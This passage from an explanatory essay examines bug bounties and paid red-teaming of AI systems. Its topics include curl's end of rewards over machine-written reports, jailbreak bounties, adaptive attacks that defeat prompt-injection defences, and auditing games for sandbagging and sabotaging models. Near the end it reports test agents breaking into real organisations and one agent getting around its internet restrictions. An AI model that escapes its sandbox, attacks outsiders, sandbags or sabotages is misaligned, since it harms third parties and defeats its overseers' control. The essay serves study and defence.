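The higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive newcomers, though not noticeably more newcomers overall, and existing hunters turned towards the more valuable targets. Both effects may be smaller for a company that copies Google. No other large programme raised its rewards in that period, so some of the extra effort may have been drawn away from other companies' bounties.

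### The cost of reading bad reports

Checking a report takes an engineer's time even when the report is worthless. Suppose a company spends $100 to check each report and pays $1,000 for each valid flaw.

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports checked per valid flaw | Cost of sorting | Total cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $200 | $1,200 |
| 20% | 5 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 5% | 20 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

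At 5%, the company spends twice as much on reading reports as on rewards. If half the valid reports describe flaws the company already knows about, the sorting cost per new flaw doubles again.

Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of the submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, according to Laszka and colleagues. On HackerOne the figure was 54% before the platform began trying to reduce it. Some of these reports were spam, some described flaws that didn't exist, and others concerned systems outside the programmes' scope.

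Many hunters could have filtered out such reports themselves, but they had no reason to. Imagine a hunter with ten suspected flaws, of which two are real. Checking them all would take her two more days, and she would earn the same two rewards if she submitted all ten unchecked. In Laszka and colleagues' model, hunters therefore spend no time checking unless the company gives them a reason to.

They compared three remedies:

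- The company accepts reports only from hunters with a high enough share of valid ones.
- It limits how many reports each hunter can send in a given period.
- It deducts money from a hunter's rewards for each invalid report, which was their own proposal.

When every hunter in the model was good at checking, an accuracy requirement raised the company's net benefit by 70%, deductions by 69% and a limit on numbers by 55%. When the model also included a group that was bad at checking, deductions raised it by 52%, the accuracy requirement by 31% and the limit by 13%. Deductions let each hunter decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas an accuracy requirement holds everyone to the same standard. If the bounty was low, all three could drive hunters away.

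These percentages depend on numbers the researchers chose, such as a report being worth ten times what it costs to process. HackerOne has used the first two remedies and says that together they cut its share of invalid reports to around 25%.

Each remedy has a drawback that the model doesn't fully account for. A newcomer has no record of accuracy, so a strict accuracy requirement could shut out the people Maillart and colleagues found most valuable. Deductions don't hurt a hunter who never sends a valid report, because there is nothing to deduct from. Schechter wanted testers to pay for processing each report, which would solve that problem, but Laszka and colleagues say the charge would deter many hunters and that nobody has adopted it.

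A company can also invite only hunters it trusts. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses proposals to run invitation-only programmes, raise the reward with each valid report from the same hunter, and give good hunters grants even if they find nothing. The firm argues that such a programme differs little from hiring consultants to audit the code, and asks how hunters can earn an invitation before they've had a chance to build a reputation. Trail of Bits sells code audits, so it stands to gain if companies accept this argument, but the grants do move a bounty back towards a flat fee.

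### Exaggerated flaws and neglected ones

Hunters also have a reason to exaggerate, since a severe flaw earns more than a minor one. An exaggerated report can take longer to deal with than a false one, because the flaw is real and the argument is about how much it matters. Requiring a working demonstration of the attack, as Ozment recommends, settles many of these arguments quickly because the hunter has to show the damage.

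Paying for each flaw also discourages hunters from doing slow work. Suppose a hunter values her time at $500 a day. If a flaw takes two days to look for and she has an even chance of finding it, the search is worthwhile for any reward above $2,000. If it takes 40 days and she has a one in four chance, the reward must be above $80,000. If there is also an even chance that somebody else reports the flaw first, it must be above $160,000. Google's old maximum of $31,337 would not have justified the 40-day search, while the new maximum might if she expected no competition.

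A salaried tester can spend 40 days on a single suspicion if her manager agrees. Google's occasional grants to top hunters similarly support long investigations. A company that relied on its bounty alone would probably receive many reports of flaws that are quick to find, but very few of flaws that take a long time to find.

Most hunters earn little. In the Chrome and Firefox programmes, Finifter and colleagues found that the typical recipient had received only one reward and that hunting usually paid less than a full-time job. Their data covered only people who had been paid at least once. At Google, the vast majority of newcomers never find a flaw in a product. The company benefits from their searching without paying for it, although it can't tell how much they searched. Many hunters take part for the reputation or the fun, and some programmes offer no money at all.

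### Machine-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

The triage arithmetic depends on reports taking some effort to write, which used to limit the number of bad ones. A language model can now write a plausible account of a flaw in seconds, whether or not the flaw exists.

Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its creator, Stenberg (2026), puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. The small team that maintains it offered a bug bounty through HackerOne from April 2019. Stenberg estimates that 30% to 70% of submissions were what he calls AI slop, up from none two years earlier, though he found the exact rate hard to assess.

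The team banned offenders at once, publicly shamed some of them, and asked reporters to say beforehand whether they had used AI. But many reporters sincerely believed they had found a flaw because they couldn't tell the model's errors from facts, and threats work poorly on people who think they are right. Stenberg also wanted to keep the project open to reports from anyone, which ruled out the strictest filters.

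Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in the announcement quoted in LWN's *Stenberg* that the bad reports took "a serious mental toll" and could be slow to disprove. He also suspected some reporters of bad faith, because they tried to twist whatever they found into a critical flaw and rarely helped improve curl. From February, curl would accept reports through GitHub and offer no reward, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026).

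AI had also been helping people find real flaws in curl. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The project was also working with companies that build AI code-analysis tools, including Aisle Research and ZeroPath.

The complaint had changed within about two months of the bounty's end. Stenberg describes what curl has faced since about March 2026 as "high quality chaos". Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were sending junk in the hope of payment. But AI models were also improving quickly, and better models would have produced better reports too. We can't separate the two causes from one project's experience, but it does show that good reports can keep arriving after the rewards end, at least for a program as famous as curl.

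In May 2026 Stenberg reported on a scan of curl's code by a new model from the AI company Anthropic, which had offered open-source projects access to it through the Linux Foundation. The scan produced five findings. According to Tsai's extracts, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and one as an ordinary bug, and judged the other three to be false alarms about limitations already described in curl's documentation. One vulnerability in five findings matches the 20% row of the triage table, even though the scan involved no payment per flaw. Other AI tools had already checked curl's code, so the new model may have done worse than it would on a program that had been checked less.

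When models make it cheap to search for flaws, many bounty hunters may run the same model on the same code. They will then tend to find the same flaws, so the company gets more duplicates and less of the variety that makes a crowd useful. It could run the model itself first and pay bounties only for flaws the model misses. Criminals can run the model too, so by Schechter's measure each improvement in it lowers the cost to break any system whose owner hasn't yet run it. For curl, finding flaws no longer limits the work. A maintainer still has to check each good report and write the repair, but a bounty pays only the person who found the flaw.

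## How have rewarded attackers been used to test AI systems?

AI companies now also pay outsiders to attack their models, but a report about a model is harder to settle than a report about ordinary software. When a bug hunter reports a flaw in curl, a maintainer can run the code, watch it fail and write a fix. With a model, the company and the finder may disagree about whether it failed, and an attack that worked for the finder may not work for the person checking it.

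### What counts as a failure?

When a tester gets a chatbot to talk about a poison, someone has to decide before paying her whether the answer is a usable recipe or closer to an encyclopedia entry. Attacks on a bank's systems are easier to judge, because a tester who can alter transfers has plainly broken in.

A dispute of this kind had large consequences in June 2026, just after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards that restrict its use in areas such as cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards with a prompt, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Later that week the US government, reportedly citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. *Feds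 freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the order followed a research paper on ways around the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty specialist who said she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, told Lyons that the supposed jailbreak was simply a request to fix some code.

Counts of jailbreaks depend on the same kind of judgement. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The figures come from 0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI flaws and used its own definition of a jailbreak. They suggest that Fable 5 resists old attacks much better than the Opus models, but they can't show how well it would resist new ones.

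A language model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but a reviewer who tries it five times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures and may reject a valid finding. A bounty for AI failures therefore needs a rule about how many attempts a reviewer should make.

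Repairs are harder too, because a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still comply when the wording changes slightly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with two general kinds of attack on its filters by having one filter read the user's question and the model's answer together, rather than by blocking the attacks one by one. Bounty reports are useful here mainly as samples of underlying weaknesses. One design change may address ten jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, whereas blocking each of them separately might achieve very little.

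### Early tests and easy targets

AI companies called their tests red-teaming before they had agreed on what the term meant. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as the public contest at DEF CON. Some organisers tested once and stopped, while others used the first results to decide where to look next. Some asked testers to look for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, but more asked them to look for "harmful" behaviour in general.

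The testers' working conditions affected what they found. Hand-picked experts usually had plenty of time, and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards. Crowdworkers had a time limit, and some kept returning to subjects where the model failed easily. Feffer and colleagues warn that risks that are harder to test may have gone untested. These crowdworkers were paid by the hour, so a short deadline can apparently discourage slow searches much as a bounty does.

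The organisers had no standard for what to disclose, and they published examples of failures in only three of the six cases. Anthropic disclosed the most, releasing all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to protect. They relied on public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

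### Defences that nobody had seriously attacked

Developers of a new safeguard normally test it themselves before publishing it. These self-tests have a poor record, going back to defences against images altered to fool image classifiers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences of this kind and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated thirteen more, even though the developers had tried to design attacks suited to their own defences.

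In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

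The difference came mainly from the attacks. The developers had typically replayed a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program, without adapting either to the defence they were testing. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods that try an attack, score the result and improve on it. The table shows some of their prompt injection results against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

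| Defence | Standard attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard looked perfect when tested only with the standard attack. PIGuard held up better than the other defences against adapted attacks, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to break, with attacks succeeding in 47% of cases when it used Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised that figure too.

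The developers needn't have been dishonest. A researcher who has built a defence wants to publish it, and spending another month trying to break it can only delay the paper or make it unpublishable. An attacker who breaks a defence has a result to publish. Carlini co-wrote all three studies and Tramèr the last two, so researchers can evidently build a reputation in this field by breaking other people's work.

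The attackers' independence explains less of their success, since Model Armor is a Google product and several of the people who attacked it work for Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand, because a defence's designer is often best placed to see its weaknesses.

### What the prize money added

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest for human attackers, which drew more than 500 people. The top seven shared $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner. Each challenge carried a further $200 prize for the shortest successful attack. A rival could take this prize by finding a shorter one, so competitors had a reason to keep working after their first success.

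The researchers could compare the contestants with an automated search, which the researchers ran themselves, on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For every combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people were trying and the search ran only once on each combination. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

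This is good evidence that a motivated crowd finds failures that a program misses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the money, because there was no unpaid crowd for comparison, and some contestants would surely have taken part for fun.

Their contest also shows how much a failure rate depends on what the assessor counts. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of contestants' submissions worked on any of the models tested. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure even though contestants had beaten the defence. Submissions succeeded more often against some other defences than against no defence. On one of Google's smaller models, 9% of submissions worked with no defence and 24% worked with PromptGuard. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model weaker. Contestants could choose where to spend their effort, so a success rate from a contest partly measures who tried and how hard.

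### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic has run the best-documented bounty for AI safeguards. It tested "constitutional classifiers", filters trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The company was looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a subject. Building a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur would need correct help with most of them, so one leaked answer is much less alarming than a universal jailbreak.

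*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round. Anthropic worked with HackerOne, received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It gave them ten forbidden questions, explained how the safeguards fitted together and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. Anthropic says the round lasted two months.

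About 183 people actively took part. From usage logs and a survey, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and none answered more than five at full detail. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 per hour of work, which is cheap for skilled testing.

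The grading was the weak point. A language model judged whether an answer was harmful by comparing it with a list of key facts from an unprotected model's answer. An answer that scored at least half as well as the unprotected one earned money. Attackers found that very long answers gained points because of their length, and many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the filters. A software company can check an exaggerated claim by asking for a working demonstration, but nobody could responsibly ask these attackers to demonstrate that their recipe made a weapon.

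One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the filter had worked. An error in the set-up was letting a little text through after the filter had triggered. The result would have been just as useful to a real attacker, so the finding was valuable even though it wasn't the kind Anthropic had asked for.

Two features of this first round make the clean result less impressive. The filters would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and no company could sell a system that did that. The bounty also paid in full for answers with half the normal detail, so hunters had no reason to keep improving a successful method. The shortest-attack prize in Nasr and colleagues' contest avoids the second problem.

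Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the filters to the public in February 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that someone passed all eight levels within six days, after about 3,700 hours of collective effort and 300,000 messages. No one had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had a true universal jailbreak. The tests aren't directly comparable, because the questions and participants differed. But a team that had stopped after the first round would have overestimated the filters.

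### Later rounds, and a result from outside

Anthropic ran a second bounty on an updated version of the filters and raised the top reward to $25,000. It has since made the programme permanent. Anthropic says one aim is to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating.

Cunningham and colleagues report on four versions of the filters. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions, and the researchers called a flaw high-risk if it let attackers get answers to more than five of them at half the normal detail. A universal jailbreak had to produce answers to all eight.

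| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The everyday version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. This result is much more useful than the first because customers could use this version.

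The ranking of the versions is less certain than it looks. If the everyday version had been exactly as weak as the two-stage one, attackers would have found about 1.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, and there would have been nearly an even chance of their finding one or none. Even if it had been as weak as the previous generation, the chance would have been about 12%. (Both figures assume that every attempt was equally likely to succeed, which is certainly wrong, since skilled attackers do better.)

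The two-stage version has a zero in the last column, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the British and American governments' AI institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions. The bounty drew hundreds of thousands of attempts but didn't produce the universal jailbreaks that a few specialists found by other means. A company that relied on the bounty alone would have issued a clean report on a system that experts could break.

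### OpenAI raises its price

OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties on biological and chemical dangers. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July with a ten-question challenge for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed in August and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team that did it with several prompts.

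OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five. The prompt also had to work in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) that the programme would become permanent and private, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

The rising rewards don't necessarily mean that the safeguards are getting stronger. The task also changed, and OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed it, or because it wanted more skilled attackers than it had been getting.

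OpenAI's terms weaken some of the incentives that make bounties work. In the 2025 and spring 2026 rounds, only the first hunter to succeed could count on the full reward, so anyone who expected strong competition had less reason to start. Participants in the current programme must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it harder for them to earn a reputation from what they find. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software, because a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, but it also means that outsiders learn only what OpenAI chooses to tell them.

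### Prize contests for attacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as produce text, such as sending emails, editing code or making purchases. Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, has held two large contests to see whether people can make agents break their rules.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Its sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller contest. Its participants could attack only through material that the agent would read while working, and in most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

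| | First contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

Chrome and Firefox paid more than $1,000 for a typical flaw, so failures in AI agents look very cheap by comparison. Part of the difference arises because a browser company pays once for each distinct flaw, whereas the later contest removed only exact copies of an attack and counted a slightly reworded version as another success. Still, attackers in the first contest got every model to show every kind of bad behaviour at least once. When the organisers replayed a selection of the best attacks, most models, including two that hadn't been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly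 every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

The number of successful attacks in the later contest also kept rising until the end, roughly in line with the number of attempts, whereas reports to an ordinary bug bounty usually drop off within weeks. This doesn't prove that the supply of really new attacks is endless, because the models didn't change during the contest and participants could rework methods that had already worked. Still, a company shouldn't expect to make an agent safe by collecting attacks until they stop coming.

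The contests were designed to limit favouritism. Participants didn't know which company had made the model they were attacking, and in the later contest each saw a different set of made-up names. In the first contest, an AI system judged each claim, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts at the UK institute. The later contest used a program to check what the agent had done and a model to judge its reply. The company that made the agent did not decide whether an attack counted, although several AI companies had helped to design the scenarios.

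Success rates in the later contest ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance differences in who attacked each model can't explain a gap this wide, since most models faced similar numbers of people. Even 0.5% is a high rate for an agent that reads hundreds of emails from strangers. More capable models weren't reliably safer in either contest.

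Registration figures can exaggerate how much testing took place. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a security training company. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. Nearly all of them solved the first challenge, and about a third solved the last. A safeguard that stops two-thirds of participants still fails against the other third, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized effect on their results.

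### Do testers stage the failures?

Some researchers think AI testers contrive situations to produce alarming behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made this criticism of research into whether AI models "scheme", or secretly pursue their own aims. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields read human qualities into what they saw, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test.

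The criticism matters more when testers are rewarded for finding failures. A tester could instruct a model to reach a goal at all costs, design the test so that the model can reach it only by lying, and then report that the model lies. The report would be literally true. The confirmation rule that protects software bounties wouldn't help, because anyone who repeated the test would get the same result.

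Having different people design the tests and attack the models removes much of this temptation. In the Gray Swan contests, the organisers wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as a failure before the attackers started, so no attacker could win by inventing an easier test. The organisers might still prefer striking results, since these bring attention and future sponsors. In research on scheming, a tester can also run the same scenario with and without an instruction to win at all costs, and report both results. If the model lies only when given that instruction, readers can decide how much that worries them.

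An artificial test can also be the right one, as long as the report makes clear what it measures. Attackers in the later Gray Swan contest could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would rarely know so much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single attack, and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks in real life. The upper bound is useful to a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its bank account, but estimating how many people such attacks will harm next year requires different evidence.

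### Should a red team try to win?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to treating red-teaming as a contest to collect the most "gotcha" flags. They see it as a cooperative exercise in critical thinking. In their view, a red team should include lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as hackers. It should start before anyone has built anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They also argue that people will talk openly about their mistakes only if nobody is trying to assign blame.

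Much of this is right, and a bounty can't replace it. Nobody will earn a $25,000 bounty by pointing out that a hospital shouldn't have bought its chatbot. Prize contests test a finished model against a list of failures chosen in advance, so they are bad at revealing that the list is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that a finding is useless if nobody follows it up, as the American weapons testers had learned.

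But cooperation doesn't solve the problem of hidden effort. The developers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke knew their systems well and were free to probe them, but they lacked a strong reason to keep attacking after the first reassuring result. A friendly internal team may stop at the same point, particularly if the launch date is near.

The two approaches can also work together, as when attackers and defenders replay a European bank test. An AI company could likewise hold open discussions while designing a product and pay outsiders to break it once it is built.

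### When the test reaches real systems

Red teams can do damage, so banks insist on rules of engagement. AI testing adds a new risk of damage because the model under test may itself be the attacker. Developers measure how dangerous a model is by telling it to break into practice systems, and in 2026 some models broke into real systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

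These organisations had not agreed to be attacked, unlike a bank undergoing a red-team exercise. OpenAI tightened its controls, held back work that didn't meet them and paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, it announced a much wider pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. That pause also covered tests in which its most capable models use tools. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity evaluations. During such a halt, outside assessors can't look for the kind of failure that caused it.

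## What does it show when a motivated assessor finds nothing?

In the worked example of 1,000 systems, where a diligent assessor detects 90% of serious flaws, a clean report from her cut the chance of such a flaw from 20% to 2.4%. Someone reading a real clean report doesn't know the assessor's detection probability. A large bonus shows only that the assessor had a reason to look, so the reader needs other evidence of how good the search was.

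### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose an assessor picks 300 customer requests to a chatbot at random, and none produces a harmful answer. If the chatbot failed on 1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. The assessor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

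More generally, if the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

The trials have to be independent. If the assessor wrote 30 requests and reworded each of them ten times, she may have learned little more than she would have from 30 trials, in which case the bound is nearer 10% than 1%. She also has to notice every failure. If her grading misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 2%.

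The 3/*n* rule limits how often ordinary use will produce a failure, but it doesn't apply to an attacker, because he doesn't choose his requests at random. Suppose one request in a million gets past the safeguards. An assessor who tries 300 random requests has a 0.03% chance of finding one. An attacker who works out what such a request looks like can send it every time and pass it on to others.

The same problem affects published success rates. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can concentrate on whatever still works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter test, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt they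 are allowed. In a separate test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 300 of them would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Planting flaws to measure the search

A company can estimate an assessor's detection probability by planting flaws in the system. Suppose it plants 20, and the assessor finds 14 of them (70%) along with 7 real ones. If she also found 70% of the real flaws, there were about 10 of them (7 / 0.7), and about three remain.

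The method also works when she finds no real flaws. If she had found the same 14 planted flaws and nothing else, she would have had a 30% chance of missing a single real flaw, but only a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of missing three. The company could then be fairly confident that there were fewer than three. If she had found none of the planted flaws either, her clean report would be very weak evidence that there were no real ones.

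With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. Finding 14 of them is compatible with a true detection probability from about 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real flaws between 8 and 15.

More seriously, planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. If the assessor is half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, her 7 findings suggest there are 20 real flaws, 13 of them still undiscovered. The company would also overrate her if she could recognise planted flaws by some accidental sign, such as the date on a file. The company should plant the flaws in a copy of the system so that none are left in the live one.

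### What two teams find in common

Two teams can estimate how many flaws remain by searching the same system separately, without anyone planting flaws in it. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. If so, its 10 are about half of the total, and the system has about 20. Together the teams found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

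The answer depends heavily on the overlap. With 5 flaws in common the estimate would be 24, and with 8 it would be 15.

The calculation assumes that the flaws the first team found are no easier for the second team to find than the other flaws. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone. If a system has 10 obvious flaws that both teams find and 50 obscure ones that neither finds, the formula gives a total of 10, and the teams will conclude that they have found everything. Teams that trained together, or that use the same AI model to search, are especially likely to make this mistake. If each team instead concentrates on a different part of the system, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

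Bug bounties that pay only for the first report of a flaw are a poor source of these figures, even though many hunters search separately. A hunter who suspects that somebody else has already reported a flaw has no reason to write it up, so the recorded overlap will be too small and the product will look worse than it is. The method also fails when both teams find nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so planted flaws are a better check on a clean report.

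### Searching AI models for planted behaviour

An AI developer can plant a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an exercise in which teams searched a model for an objective the researchers had trained into it. Later exercises also included harmless models, which made it possible for searchers to accuse a model falsely.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the searchers. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different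 prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

The searchers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after training on a single correct demonstration. But harmless models sometimes improved with training too, and the searchers still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't calculate a detection rate from so few models and a single team of searchers.

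*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind exercise at Anthropic. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models. They ran an automated auditing program on all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does similar work on Anthropic's real models before release, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

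An assessor who relied on the automated program's own summary and average scores would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The program had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when the program averaged thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

These saboteurs were also easier to catch than a careful one would be, because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing. And with only three saboteurs, Bowman would have caught them all 5% of the time even if his chance of catching each one had been just 37%.

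Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to get more reliable figures. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of text for the tested model to continue.

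Success depended strongly on whether the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the investigator caught more than 80% of the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with the models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had also used the stronger of two methods to train them not to confess. An assessor who practised only on models trained on documents would therefore greatly overestimate her detection probability. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misbehaving model would resemble, if either.

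Different tools also found different behaviours. One set of ready-made test conversations did slightly worse than ordinary chat overall, yet in 41 of 64 attempts it exposed models that deferred too much to users, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. An assessor who used only one tool could therefore report no problems and miss behaviour that another tool would have easily exposed.

Exercises with harmless models are especially useful when assessors are paid for findings, because those assessors have an incentive to accuse too many models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor whose rate of false accusations depended on which question it had asked the models. Its most common mistake was to report a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

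### How long does it take to break?

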